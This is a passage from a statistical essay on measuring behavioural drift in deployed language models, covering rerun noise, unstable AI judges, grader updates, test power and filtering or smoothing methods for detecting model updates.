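*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change a model's answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. A host that moves unchanged weights to new chips could therefore change some answers unintentionally.

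Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, run through OpenAI's API, and 9% for a small Llama model on the researcher's own machine. Replacing a few words in the prompts with synonyms raised these figures to 57% and 27%. Batching can't explain the variation in the Llama model, which processed one request at a time. This is a small study by one author, and any change of wording counted as a new answer.

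Most changes in wording don't affect a disposition score. For example, a grader who checks whether an answer takes a side would score "Queens, New York" and "New York City" the same. Rounding can affect the score when a model is almost equally likely to begin with a refusal or an answer, which is the kind of near-tie the B3IT method looks for. A test with many borderline questions will therefore have a higher rerun baseline than one with clear-cut questions, but borderline questions are also the most informative about a latent trait.

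### A judge that failed its reliability test

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), the most thorough recent study of this kind of noise, began as an attempt to test whether a language model could tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. Zhu and Zhang first required their AI judge to pass a reliability check, and they preregistered the passing scores so that they could not lower them later. The judge failed the check in two separate campaigns, so they published that result instead in September 2026.

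In the first campaign, the judge read part of each of four candidate solutions and gave each one a probability of being correct. When this was repeated, the probabilities changed by a median of only 0.007. But the order of the four solutions was much less stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.40, when Zhu and Zhang had required at least 0.90. The solutions were almost tied, so tiny fluctuations were enough to change their order. In about 84% of the tasks, all four were right or all four were wrong, and the median gap between the two closest probabilities was 0.0000000003.

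More data would not have fixed this, because averaging reduces noise but can't create a difference between solutions that are effectively tied. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with up to 500 judgments per solution, or 748,000 requests in total, and it failed all 500 simulated checks.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78% did. Every technical record was in order, with all the requests arriving and the model name in the responses unchanged.

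Other measures show much more agreement. The judge's top choice was the same in 95% of the repeats, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions were in the same order. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and one swapped pair is enough to prevent an exact match. All three figures describe the same 100 repeats, so a researcher who chose among them afterward could report either a serious failure or near-perfect stability. Testers should therefore choose a measure that matches their claim before they see the data. For example, someone who tracks how often a model takes a side needs a rerun baseline for that yes-or-no score, but the text doesn't have to be identical across reruns.

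Rankings also varied within a day on other services. Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests to models from four providers, and the median share of same-day rankings that matched was 88% for DeepSeek, 85% for OpenAI, 78% for Qwen and 74% for Mistral. The "system fingerprints" that some services return did not help explain the mismatches. On OpenAI's API, rankings matched 85% of the time when they had the same fingerprint and 88% of the time when they had different ones.

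They also ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant software. With no other traffic, 98.7% of its well-formed rankings matched. When they added eight streams of background requests, only 89.3% did, so the rate of disagreement rose by a factor of 8.4. Load alone can therefore produce instability as large as that on commercial services, though this doesn't prove that load is the cause there. In contrast to Thinking Machines' result, batch-invariant software did not fully solve the problem on this server.

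### Differences between days

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. If the judge had changed between the days, runs on different days would have matched less often than runs on the same day. The median match rate was 80.0% between days and 80.5% within a day. The original 78% match rate was therefore ordinary noise, which repeated runs in a single afternoon could have revealed.

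They repeated the experiment over five more days in August 2026. The median share of matching rankings was 81.0% across days and 81.5% within a day. Noise varied by day, with the within-day share ranging from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing they had recorded beforehand distinguished the worst day from the others. A baseline from reruns on one good day may therefore slightly underestimate the noise on another day.

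There is reason to expect larger daily differences on some services. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that people use chatbots most during working hours, and that the steps hosts take to keep responses fast under heavy load can also make answers worse. If so, a difference between results from a Tuesday afternoon and a Sunday night could be mistaken for drift. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a small test of this, in which GPT-4.1 was run repeatedly on a data-analysis task over five days that included a weekend. Responses were faster on the weekend, but average scores were fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal given earlier failure rates.

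Daily testing doesn't show whether a model has really changed unless someone also repeats the test within a day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes about 105 pass-or-fail tasks, such as identifying a bird in a photograph or decoding a word. The researchers ran the tasks on 16 models at 2 a.m. each day from August 17 to 31, 2026, though they tested some models less often to save money. Scores went up and down enough to change the models' ranking, with no consistent trend for any model. The researchers conclude that models may both improve and get worse after release.

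Chance could explain much of this. Each model had one attempt at each task. If a model had a 73% chance of passing every task, its score would vary by about 4 points from day to day without any change in the model. That overstates the noise, since a model will pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. But even if only a third of the tasks were uncertain, with even odds of passing, the score would vary by almost 3 points, and the gap between two such models by about 4. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, so they would often have swapped places even if neither had changed. The largest swings were in two DeepSeek models that took only the text tasks, about a third of the total, and scores are noisier on a shorter test.

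In a trial run of GardenBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between July 26 and 27. The drop may reflect a real change, since OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had changed the model after release, but chance also occasionally produces a slight drop in a single day. A few extra runs on each of those days would have helped to tell which it was.

### When the grader changes

A simple calculation shows how much apparent drift an update to an AI grader can cause. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers take a side. A grader correctly recognizes 95% of these, and it wrongly flags 5% of the neutral answers. The measured rate is then

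0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32.0%

If an update to the grader doubles its false alarm rate to 10%, the measured rate rises by 3.5 percentage points to 35.5%, even though the model has not changed.

Using a dated snapshot as the grader helps but does not make it perfectly stable, since Zhu and Zhang's judge was a dated snapshot too. Small changes to the grader's instructions can also have large effects. An early version of Zhu and Zhang's judge answered "A" or "B", and its ranking of the solutions tended to reverse when they switched which letter meant "correct".

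A grader can also be more sensitive to some mistakes than to others. Zhu and Zhang built 85 sets of ten solutions, each with one correct solution and nine containing a deliberate error, and had the judge rank every set four times. It usually ranked the correct solution above a wrong one, but its success depended more on the error's type than on its size. For one group of large errors, it ranked the correct solution higher only a third of the time, though there were just 36 comparisons. If an update changed the kinds of mistakes a model makes, such a judge's assessment of quality might change even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

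The simplest protection is to save every answer. When a new model version arrives, the tester can have the current grader score the old and new answers together, in mixed order, so that any change in the grader affects both. Rescoring the old answers also shows how much the grader has changed since last time. Li's human-scored anchor answers, described earlier, serve the same purpose for continuous monitoring.

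GardenBench checks whether an answer exactly matches the expected text instead of using an AI grader. This rule doesn't change over time, but it counts a change in formatting as a failure. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added an explanation when told not to, so their correct answers were scored as wrong. The same kind of strict scoring made GPT-4's programming appear to get much worse in 2023.

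### How much testing is enough

An example shows which kinds of extra testing are worthwhile. A tester has 200 fixed questions and wants to know whether two versions differ on them, so V drops out. Each version answers every question ten times and takes a side in about half its answers. The standard error is √(0.25/2,000), or 1.1 points, for one version's score and 1.6 points for the difference between the two.

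Now suppose that each version's score also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, for reasons that affect many questions at once. If the tester spends one day on each version, the standard error of the difference doubles:

√(2 × 1.1² + 2 × 2²) ≈ 3.2 points

The table shows the effect of changing the schedule. The last column gives the size of real change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

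| Days per version | Answers per question each day | Total answers per version | Standard error of the difference | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Collecting ten times as many answers on the same day barely helps, because the difference between days remains. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over five days reduces the standard error by more than a third without requiring more answers. It also lets the tester estimate how much the days differ, which is impossible with one day per version. But five days give only a rough estimate, so a change would have to be somewhat larger than the table shows for the tester to detect it reliably.

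The 2-point figure is an assumption. Zhu and Zhang found almost no difference between days, and on a service that stable, the first row's standard error would be close to 1.6. Spreading the answers across days is still sensible, because it requires nothing extra and protects against the occasional bad day.

If both snapshots are still available, the tester can compare them more reliably by testing them on the same days and alternating between them. Anything that affects both equally, such as heavy traffic, then cancels out. When a provider has already replaced the old version, an unchanged control model can serve a similar purpose. The tester runs the control alongside each version and subtracts any change in the control's score from the difference between the two versions' scores. A frozen model that anchors a latent scale can also be the control.

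A control helps only if the same disturbances affect it and the tested model. In the one-day example above, if the two models' daily disturbances match exactly, subtracting the control's score reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.2. If the disturbances are unrelated, subtracting adds the control's noise and raises the standard error to 4.6. Subtracting reduces the error here only if the correlation between the two models' disturbances exceeds about two thirds. An older snapshot on the same provider's API is therefore a better control for server problems than an open-weight model on the tester's own computer. The open-weight model, which nobody else can alter, is better for detecting a change in the grader or the testing software.

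Testing many behaviors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 unrelated dispositions, each at the 5% level, after an update that changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which means testing each disposition at the 0.25% level. This makes real changes harder to detect. With five days of testing and two answers per question each day, a change has to be 7.8 points instead of 5.7 for the tester to detect it 80% of the time.

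A tester can lose less statistical power by naming one or two main dispositions in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. Fan and colleagues did this by choosing the average change in scores as their primary result. Testers can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. This standard is less strict and suits a first screening. Testers who repeat the comparison every week need a sequential test, such as the betting method described earlier.

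All these calculations need estimates of the noise, and a small pilot study can supply them. Żatuchin gives a simple rule for the number of runs. If C is the variance of the real differences that a study needs to measure and R is the variance between repeated answers, the reliability of an average over n runs is

C / (C + R/n)

A reliability of 0.80, a common standard, requires n = 4R/C runs. In data on 250 different questions about brands, the real differences were large, so one or two runs were enough. In data on five variants of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs, which implies that about 54 are needed. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range that starts at 18 runs and has no upper limit. Two versions of one model often differ only slightly, so tracking drift is probably more like the gift example.

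These data come from Żatuchin's research group, which has ties to a company that sells a product based on the method. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after finding that they were based on synthetic data. The formula is standard, but it works only if testers first run a pilot on their own questions and models.

A pilot also shows whether a planned threshold is realistic. Zhu and Zhang made almost 53,000 requests in their two failed campaigns. They estimate that a pilot about 2% of that size would have shown that their judge could not meet either of their standards.

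## Choosing between smoothing and decay

Once a tester knows how noisy one round of testing is, they have to decide how much weight to give earlier rounds. Suppose a model has taken a side on about 30% of policy questions every month for a year, and this month it does so on 36%. Averaging all 13 months gives 30.5%, which would almost hide a real change. Using only this month's figure discards a year of evidence that may still be valid.

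Decay, a common method, gives each result less weight as it ages. Smoothing estimates the whole history at once and uses later results to revise earlier estimates. Both follow from the same simple model of a level that changes over time.

### Why a filter is a form of decay

In that model, each period's test result is the true level plus an error, and the level takes a random step between periods:

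y(t) = θ(t) + error, with variance V

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + step, with variance W

V now stands for all the noise in one period's estimate, including differences between days, rather than the noise in a single answer or vote. W is the evolution variance, called Δ in the Supreme Court model. The important quantity is their ratio, q = W/V.

Suppose that after last period's test, the estimate of the level had an error variance of C. The filter updates it as follows:

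1. The level may have moved since then, so the variance rises to C + W.
2. The new result has variance V. The filter moves the estimate toward it by a fraction K = (C + W)/(C + W + V) of the gap.
3. The variance of the new estimate is KV.

After enough periods the variance settles down, so C is also equal to KV. Putting that into the formula for K and dividing through by V gives K = (K + q)/(K + q + 1), or K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

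K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

In the earlier example, where a justice's estimate moved from 1.0 to 0.7, V was 0.2 and W was 0.1. Those values make q and K both exactly 0.5, so the estimate moved halfway toward the new evidence.

Each estimate is therefore (1 − K) times the previous estimate plus K times the new result. Writing out the previous estimate in the same way, again and again, gives

m(t) = K[y(t) + (1 − K)y(t−1) + (1 − K)²y(t−2) + …]

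This is exponential decay, in which every result loses a fraction K of its weight each period. The economist Milton Friedman used the formula in 1956 to describe how people forecast their income. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he justified it only informally, as a plausible way to use past income. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, credits John Muth with showing in 1960 that it is the right formula for a random walk observed with noise.

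Anyone who picks a decay rate is therefore assuming, intentionally or not, how fast the model changes. A tester who cuts the weight of old results by 10% a month is assuming that q is about 0.01.

The match is exact only in the long run and only if every test is equally precise. In the first few periods, the filter has little history, so it gives new results more weight. It also adjusts the weight when the amount of evidence changes. With q at 0.1, K is normally 27%. If the tester asks enough extra questions one month to halve V, the filter gives that month's result a weight of 43%, while a fixed decay rate would still give it 27%.

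Smoothing adds a backward pass. In the long run, the smoothed estimate for a period is K times the filtered estimate for that period plus (1 − K) times the smoothed estimate for the next one. The latest period has no later evidence, so its two estimates are identical. The choice between smoothing and decay therefore depends on whether evidence from a later period, such as June, should change the estimate for an earlier one, such as March.

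### What happens at a jump

Most documented changes in deployed models are steps, which do not fit this statistical model's assumptions. Suppose a version's level has been stable for a long time and then jumps on the day of an update. The table gives the average share of the jump that appears in each estimate. The last column uses what Shephard calls the life span, the number of periods before a result's weight falls to a tenth of its original value.

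| q | Filter, first test after the jump | Filter, fifth test after | Smoother, last test before the jump | Life span in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 99% | 28% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 79% | 42% | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39% | 48% | 23 |

With q at 0.1 and one test a month, the filter's estimate will still be missing a fifth of the change five months after the update. The smoother's estimate will already include 31% of the change two months before the update and 42% one month before. Someone reading the smoothed history might conclude that the provider had been changing the model gradually and that the release only completed the change.

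Lowering q makes both errors worse but reduces noise. When nothing has changed, the filtered estimate varies about 67% as much as a single result if q is 1, 40% as much if q is 0.1, and 22% as much if q is 0.01. No value of q gives both a steady estimate between updates and a fast response to them.

A change that soon reverses is even harder to track. Grok's replies about South Africa began and ended within a day. If a daily test had caught them, a filter with q at 0.1 would have shown 27% of the change that day. The smoother would have shown only 16%, because the normal results from the days before and after pull the estimate down. A public record of smoothed estimates could make a serious one-day incident look minor.

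### How much the Court results depend on W

Martin and Quinn chose the evolution variance themselves, so they checked whether their findings depended on it. The table shows their results beside the movement expected under the model at each value. The second-to-last column is a rough estimate of K. It assumes 73 cases per term, all with β = 1 and a cut point close to the justice's position, which makes V about 0.02.

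| Evolution variance | Typical step per term | Typical distance after 20 terms | Rough K | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0.85 | Many justices trend |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Several still trend significantly |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 | Paths become fairly flat |

They also fitted each term separately, with no smoothing at all, and many justices still changed over time.

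Martin and Quinn describe 0.01 as a large amount of smoothing because it is a hundredth of the error variance of one vote. But a term contains dozens of votes, so the variance of a whole term's evidence is far smaller, and the smoothing is milder than that ratio implies. On the rough figures above, about half the weight would go to the current term. The true K is probably lower, especially for justices at the extremes, because many real cases have cut points far from a given justice and carry less information.

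The check is good evidence that some justices moved, since the finding holds when the variance is cut tenfold. The flat paths at 0.001 are weak evidence that justices didn't move, because that setting assumes a justice will typically end up only 0.14 from the starting point after 20 terms, far less than Blackmun appears to have moved. Martin and Quinn used 0.001 for Douglas throughout, so their scores can't show much about whether he moved.

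The check also can't show which value of W is right. Someone tracking an AI model can easily repeat the check by reporting the estimated change under several values of W, and a change that appears under only one of them deserves little trust.

### Steps that are usually small and occasionally large

Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models*, try to avoid the trade-off described earlier, in which separate estimates are noisy and a random walk blurs sudden changes. They keep the random walk but draw its steps from Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but has much heavier tails.

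Heavy tails matter when a step already looks large. Under a normal distribution, a step of more than two standard deviations has about a one in 700 chance of exceeding four, so the statistical model will attribute most of a big change to noise or spread it over several periods. Under a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the chance that a step of more than two units exceeds four is about one in seven, which makes a single big step quite plausible.

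In simulations by Reuning and colleagues, the heavy-tailed model did better than the others when the trait changed rapidly and matched the ordinary random walk when it didn't. When they applied it to judges, it detected shocks in voting that the ordinary random walk had missed. So some of the steady drift in the published Court scores may be a few abrupt changes that the ordinary random walk smoothed out.

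The heavy tail has to go on the steps, not on the test errors. Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto (2013) tried both in *Robust and Trend-Following Student's t-Kalman Smoothers*. A t-distribution on the steps lets the estimate follow sudden changes, while one on the measurements makes it resist outliers, so a result far enough from the rest has almost no influence. The second option would protect a tester from a day when the grader malfunctioned, but it could also erase a real one-day incident like Grok's. The two can be combined, but nobody can tell from a single strange result whether it is an outlier or the start of a new level.

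A t-distribution still assumes that the level moves a little in every period, but a frozen snapshot behind an alias shouldn't change until the provider replaces it. *Mixture innovation* models fit that pattern better because the step in each period has a large variance with probability p and a variance close to zero otherwise. Huber, Kastner and Feldkircher (2018), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, argue that when there are only a few breaks, an ordinary random walk generates spurious movement between them.

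As a simplified example of how such a model reacts, suppose a tester knows the old level exactly, the chance of a jump in any period is 5%, and the standard deviation of jumps is five times the standard error of one test. The first column is the distance between the new result and the old level.

| Distance in standard errors | Probability of a jump | Share of the gap the estimate moves |
|---|---|---|
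| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 44% | 42% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% |

When q is 0.1, the ordinary filter moves 27% of the way in every row. The mixture model barely adjusts to small differences but adjusts almost immediately to large ones.

With mixture steps, smoothing can also make the date of a jump clearer, whereas with normal steps it blurs the date. Under the mixture, if the next result is again three standard errors from the old level, the probability that the level jumped in the first of the two periods rises from 44% to 97%.

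The answer depends on p, which the tester has to assume or estimate. Chauvin and colleagues' figure of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year would make p about 1.7% for weekly tests. The probability that a deviation of three standard errors reflects a jump then falls from 44% to 20%, but for a deviation of four it is still 88%. Many of those suspected changes may not have affected any disposition, so a realistic p could be lower.

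Bigger models can be hard to compute because each period needs its own indicator for whether a jump happened. Huber and colleagues replace the indicators with one estimated threshold for each coefficient. If the change in a period exceeds the threshold, the model treats it as a jump. Their version forecast US interest rates better than the alternatives they tried, especially in crises. A tester tracking a handful of dispositions over a few dozen periods doesn't need this shortcut.

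*Adding Regularized Horseshoes to the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models* (Binding and Koc, 2025) combines the two ideas in one distribution, the *regularized horseshoe*, which has a sharp spike at zero for periods with no change and fat tails for jumps. Binding and Koc first tested it on 225 simulated data sets in which positions sometimes broke away from their previous path. Its errors and standard errors were smaller than those of the normal and t-distributions, but only by about 2% to 7%.

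The differences were larger in estimates of how democratic countries were between 1946 and 2008, when long calm periods were interrupted by sudden coups or revolutions.

| Distribution of steps | Indicators predicted correctly | Width of intervals, compared with normal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5% | 100% |
| Student's t | 61.7% | about 60% |
| Regularized horseshoe | 62.9% | 44% |

Narrower intervals are an advantage only if they still contain the truth as often as they should, and nobody knows a country's true democracy score. The horseshoe's better predictions are more convincing evidence. Binding and Koc also tested the models on data left out of the fit, and the horseshoe predicted it much better.

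They did not repeat the exercise on the Supreme Court, because without shared cases the model would need rigid constraints to connect the terms. AI testers can avoid that by reusing questions, but they have few versions to learn from. Binding and Koc's simulations had 50 units observed over 50 periods, which is plenty of data to learn how often jumps occur and how big they are. One product with ten releases provides very little data. Pooling several companies' products would help if they change in similar ways.

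Other methods let the amount of movement vary over time. *The Dynamic Triple Gamma as a Shrinkage Process for Time-Varying Parameter Models* (Knaus and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2023) makes the size of each step depend on the size of the steps around it, so changes can cluster. Shephard lets q follow its own random walk, so decay speeds up in turbulent periods and slows down in quiet ones. He runs a thousand or more filters side by side and keeps those that predict best. Either method could suit a provider that leaves a model alone for months and then updates it several times in a few weeks, but it would take a long series to detect such a pattern.

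### Using the release date

When the provider announces an update, the model doesn't have to discover the date. The analyst can raise W for that period alone.

A standard data set on the yearly flow of the Nile shows how much this can change the results. Petris (2009), in *dlm*, first fits the ordinary model, with the same W for every year. He estimates V at 15,100 and W at 1,468, so q is about 0.1 and K is 27%, as in the jump example. He then allows extra variance in 1899 to account for a sudden drop in flow that he links to a dam at Aswan.

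| | V | W in 1899 | W in every other year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One W for all years | 15,100 | 1,468 | 1,468 |
| Extra variance in 1899 | 16,300 | 60,500 | 0.03 |

Once the model accounts for the drop in 1899, the level is essentially constant before and after it, so that single drop caused nearly all the apparent movement. The ordinary model would have discounted old data at 27% a year throughout, even though almost every year's result was good evidence about the years next to it.

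The same approach works for a model with dated releases. Suppose a tester runs five tests of one snapshot and five of the next, with the variance of movement set to zero within a snapshot and 10V at the release. The filter shows 91% of a jump after the first new test and 98% after the fifth, while the smoothed estimate for the last test before the release shows only 2% of it. But the estimate just after a release is nearly as noisy as a single test, because the filter gives little weight to the tests before it.

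Real changes can have a variance larger than 10V. Scores in Fan and colleagues' audit of open-weight models changed by an average of 8 points between generations, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points if the changes are roughly normal. If one round of testing has a standard error of 2.3 points, W at a release would be about 19 times V, and even the long-run K would be 95%. The old version's scores would then add almost nothing to the estimate for the new version, and starting afresh would give nearly the same answer. Updates within one product are probably smaller than changes between generations, so the old scores would still be of some use there.

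Setting W to zero between releases is right for the weights of a pinned snapshot but not for the rest of the system, such as the serving infrastructure. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic changed answers without any release. A tester who sets W to zero between releases will average such a fault into the snapshot's estimated level. To account for both releases and unannounced changes, the tester can use a large variance at releases and allow a small probability of a jump in every period.

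### Gaussian processes and chess ratings

A *Gaussian process* treats the whole path as one random curve rather than a series of steps, and the analyst specifies how strongly the positions at any two dates are correlated. In the dynamic item response model that Chen and colleagues built for surveys and Senate votes, the correlation depends on the gap between the dates and on a length scale. With a length scale of five periods, the correlation is 0.97 for positions one period apart, 0.52 for five periods, and 0.14 for ten.

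Chen and colleagues object to random walks mainly because uncertainty keeps growing. In the Court model, the prior variance for most justices starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 each term, reaching 4 after 30 terms. The model's prior therefore makes extreme positions much more plausible late in a career, which Chen and colleagues blame for some of the extreme Martin-Quinn scores of justices near retirement. In their own model, the prior variance is the same at every date.

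In simulations with yes-or-no answers, the Gaussian-process model's estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true positions, compared with 0.90 for a random-walk model. This test favored the Gaussian-process model because the simulated data came from smooth Gaussian-process paths. Forecasts of real survey answers are a fairer comparison. Six months ahead, the Gaussian-process model predicted 66.5% of answers correctly and the random walk 60.4%. The Gaussian-process model also lets the probability of an answer follow a more flexible curve, so the improvement may not come from its treatment of time.

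The smoothness of a Gaussian process is a drawback for tracking AI releases. Its curves have no corners or breaks, so a jump at a release would become a gentle slope on both sides of it. The curve also drifts back toward the average where there is no data, which makes no sense for a frozen model. A Gaussian process would be a reasonable choice for a system that learns continually from its users, where small changes accumulate and the trend over the past few weeks helps predict the next few.

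Rating systems for games face a similar problem to the tester's, since players improve and decline while the results keep arriving. *Elo*, the best-known system, moves a chess player's rating by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected result. *Glicko*, developed by the statistician Mark Glickman, also records how uncertain each rating is. A player with an uncertain rating moves more after a win or loss, and the uncertainty grows while the player is inactive:

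new uncertainty² = old uncertainty² + c²

where c² plays the part of W. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) places rating systems in the same statistical family as the moving-level model. A tester could treat each question as an opponent and each answer as a game.

Glicko's uncertainty about a rating grows between tests. This suits an alias that nobody has tested for six months, because the provider may have replaced the model, but not a pinned snapshot, whose old results stay valid. Like any filter, the basic system also never corrects old ratings in light of later results. That is fine for pairing players in the next tournament, but less useful for working out when a player improved.

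### Which method for which purpose

| Purpose | Estimate | Assumption about steps |
|---|---|---|
| Live alarm | Filter | A small chance of a jump in any period |
| History of a product | Smoother | Mixture, heavy-tailed or horseshoe steps |
| Announced release | Either | Large variance on the release date, little or none between releases |
| Silent update | Filter first, then smoother to find the date | A small chance of a jump in any period |
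| Continual learning | Either | Normal random walk or Gaussian process |

A live alarm can use only past evidence, so it cannot use smoothing. The tester should watch the gap between each new result and the filter's prediction rather than the estimated level, which lags. With q at 0.1, a jump of three standard errors puts the new result about 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction on the first day, when the estimated level has moved only 27% of the way to the new value. Checking the gap every day raises the false-alarm problem described earlier, so it is better to use a sequential test, such as the betting method, for the alarm. The filter can then estimate the size and direction of the change.

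For reconstructing past behavior, the smoother uses more evidence and is more precise, provided that it allows jumps. But a published estimate for March may change in June, which is awkward if a regulator has already acted on it. Publishing the filtered estimate alongside the smoothed one solves this, because readers can see both what the evidence supported at the time and the best current estimate.

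Silent updates are the hardest to handle, because neither the date nor the size is known. If log probability tracking or a similar method detects a change on a given day, the analyst can add variance on that day and treat the update almost like an announced one. The date should come from data other than the disposition scores, though. If the analyst picks a date because the scores looked different then, adding a jump at that date will exaggerate the evidence for it.

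### Choosing W by prediction

W can't be chosen by how closely the estimates follow the results. A very large W always wins that contest, because the estimates then simply copy the data, noise included. The usual method is to score each value of W by how well it predicts results before they arrive:

1. Choose a value of W and run the filter from the first period.
2. Before each new result, record the filter's prediction m and its variance F, which is C + W + V.
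3. Score the prediction as −½ log F − (y − m)²/2F. The score is low if the result is far from the prediction, and also if the prediction was needlessly vague.
4. Add up the scores, and repeat with other values of W.

The W with the highest total is the maximum likelihood estimate, and Shephard gives the same formula for his more general models. The method can also compare different distributions for the steps, such as a normal and a mixture.

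One jump can dominate the total. On a long series that is stable except for one jump of three standard errors, q = 0.01 predicts better than q = 1 in quiet periods, gaining about 0.23 points in each. But it catches up so slowly after the jump that it loses about 20 points there. Making up for one update would take roughly 88 quiet periods, which is more than seven years of monthly tests. A tester who ignores release dates will therefore tend to choose a large W and discard good evidence in every stable month, as in the first Nile model.

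Unlike people who study courts or rivers, AI testers can measure V directly by rerunning an unchanged model, but only if the reruns include all the relevant noise. In the earlier example, with a standard error of 1.1 points from answers alone and a standard deviation of 2 points between days, the true V is about 5.2. Reruns on a single afternoon would give 1.2 because they miss the variation between days. If W is 0.5, K should be about 27%, but the smaller V would raise it to about 47%, and the estimates would react too strongly to good and bad days.

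With only ten releases, many values of W will predict almost equally well, and it is more honest to report the results for several of them than for only the best one. Collecting more answers makes the choice of W less important. Cutting V to a quarter raises q from 0.1 to 0.4 and K from 27% to 46%, and with a precise enough test, the estimate for each release depends almost entirely on that release's own result.
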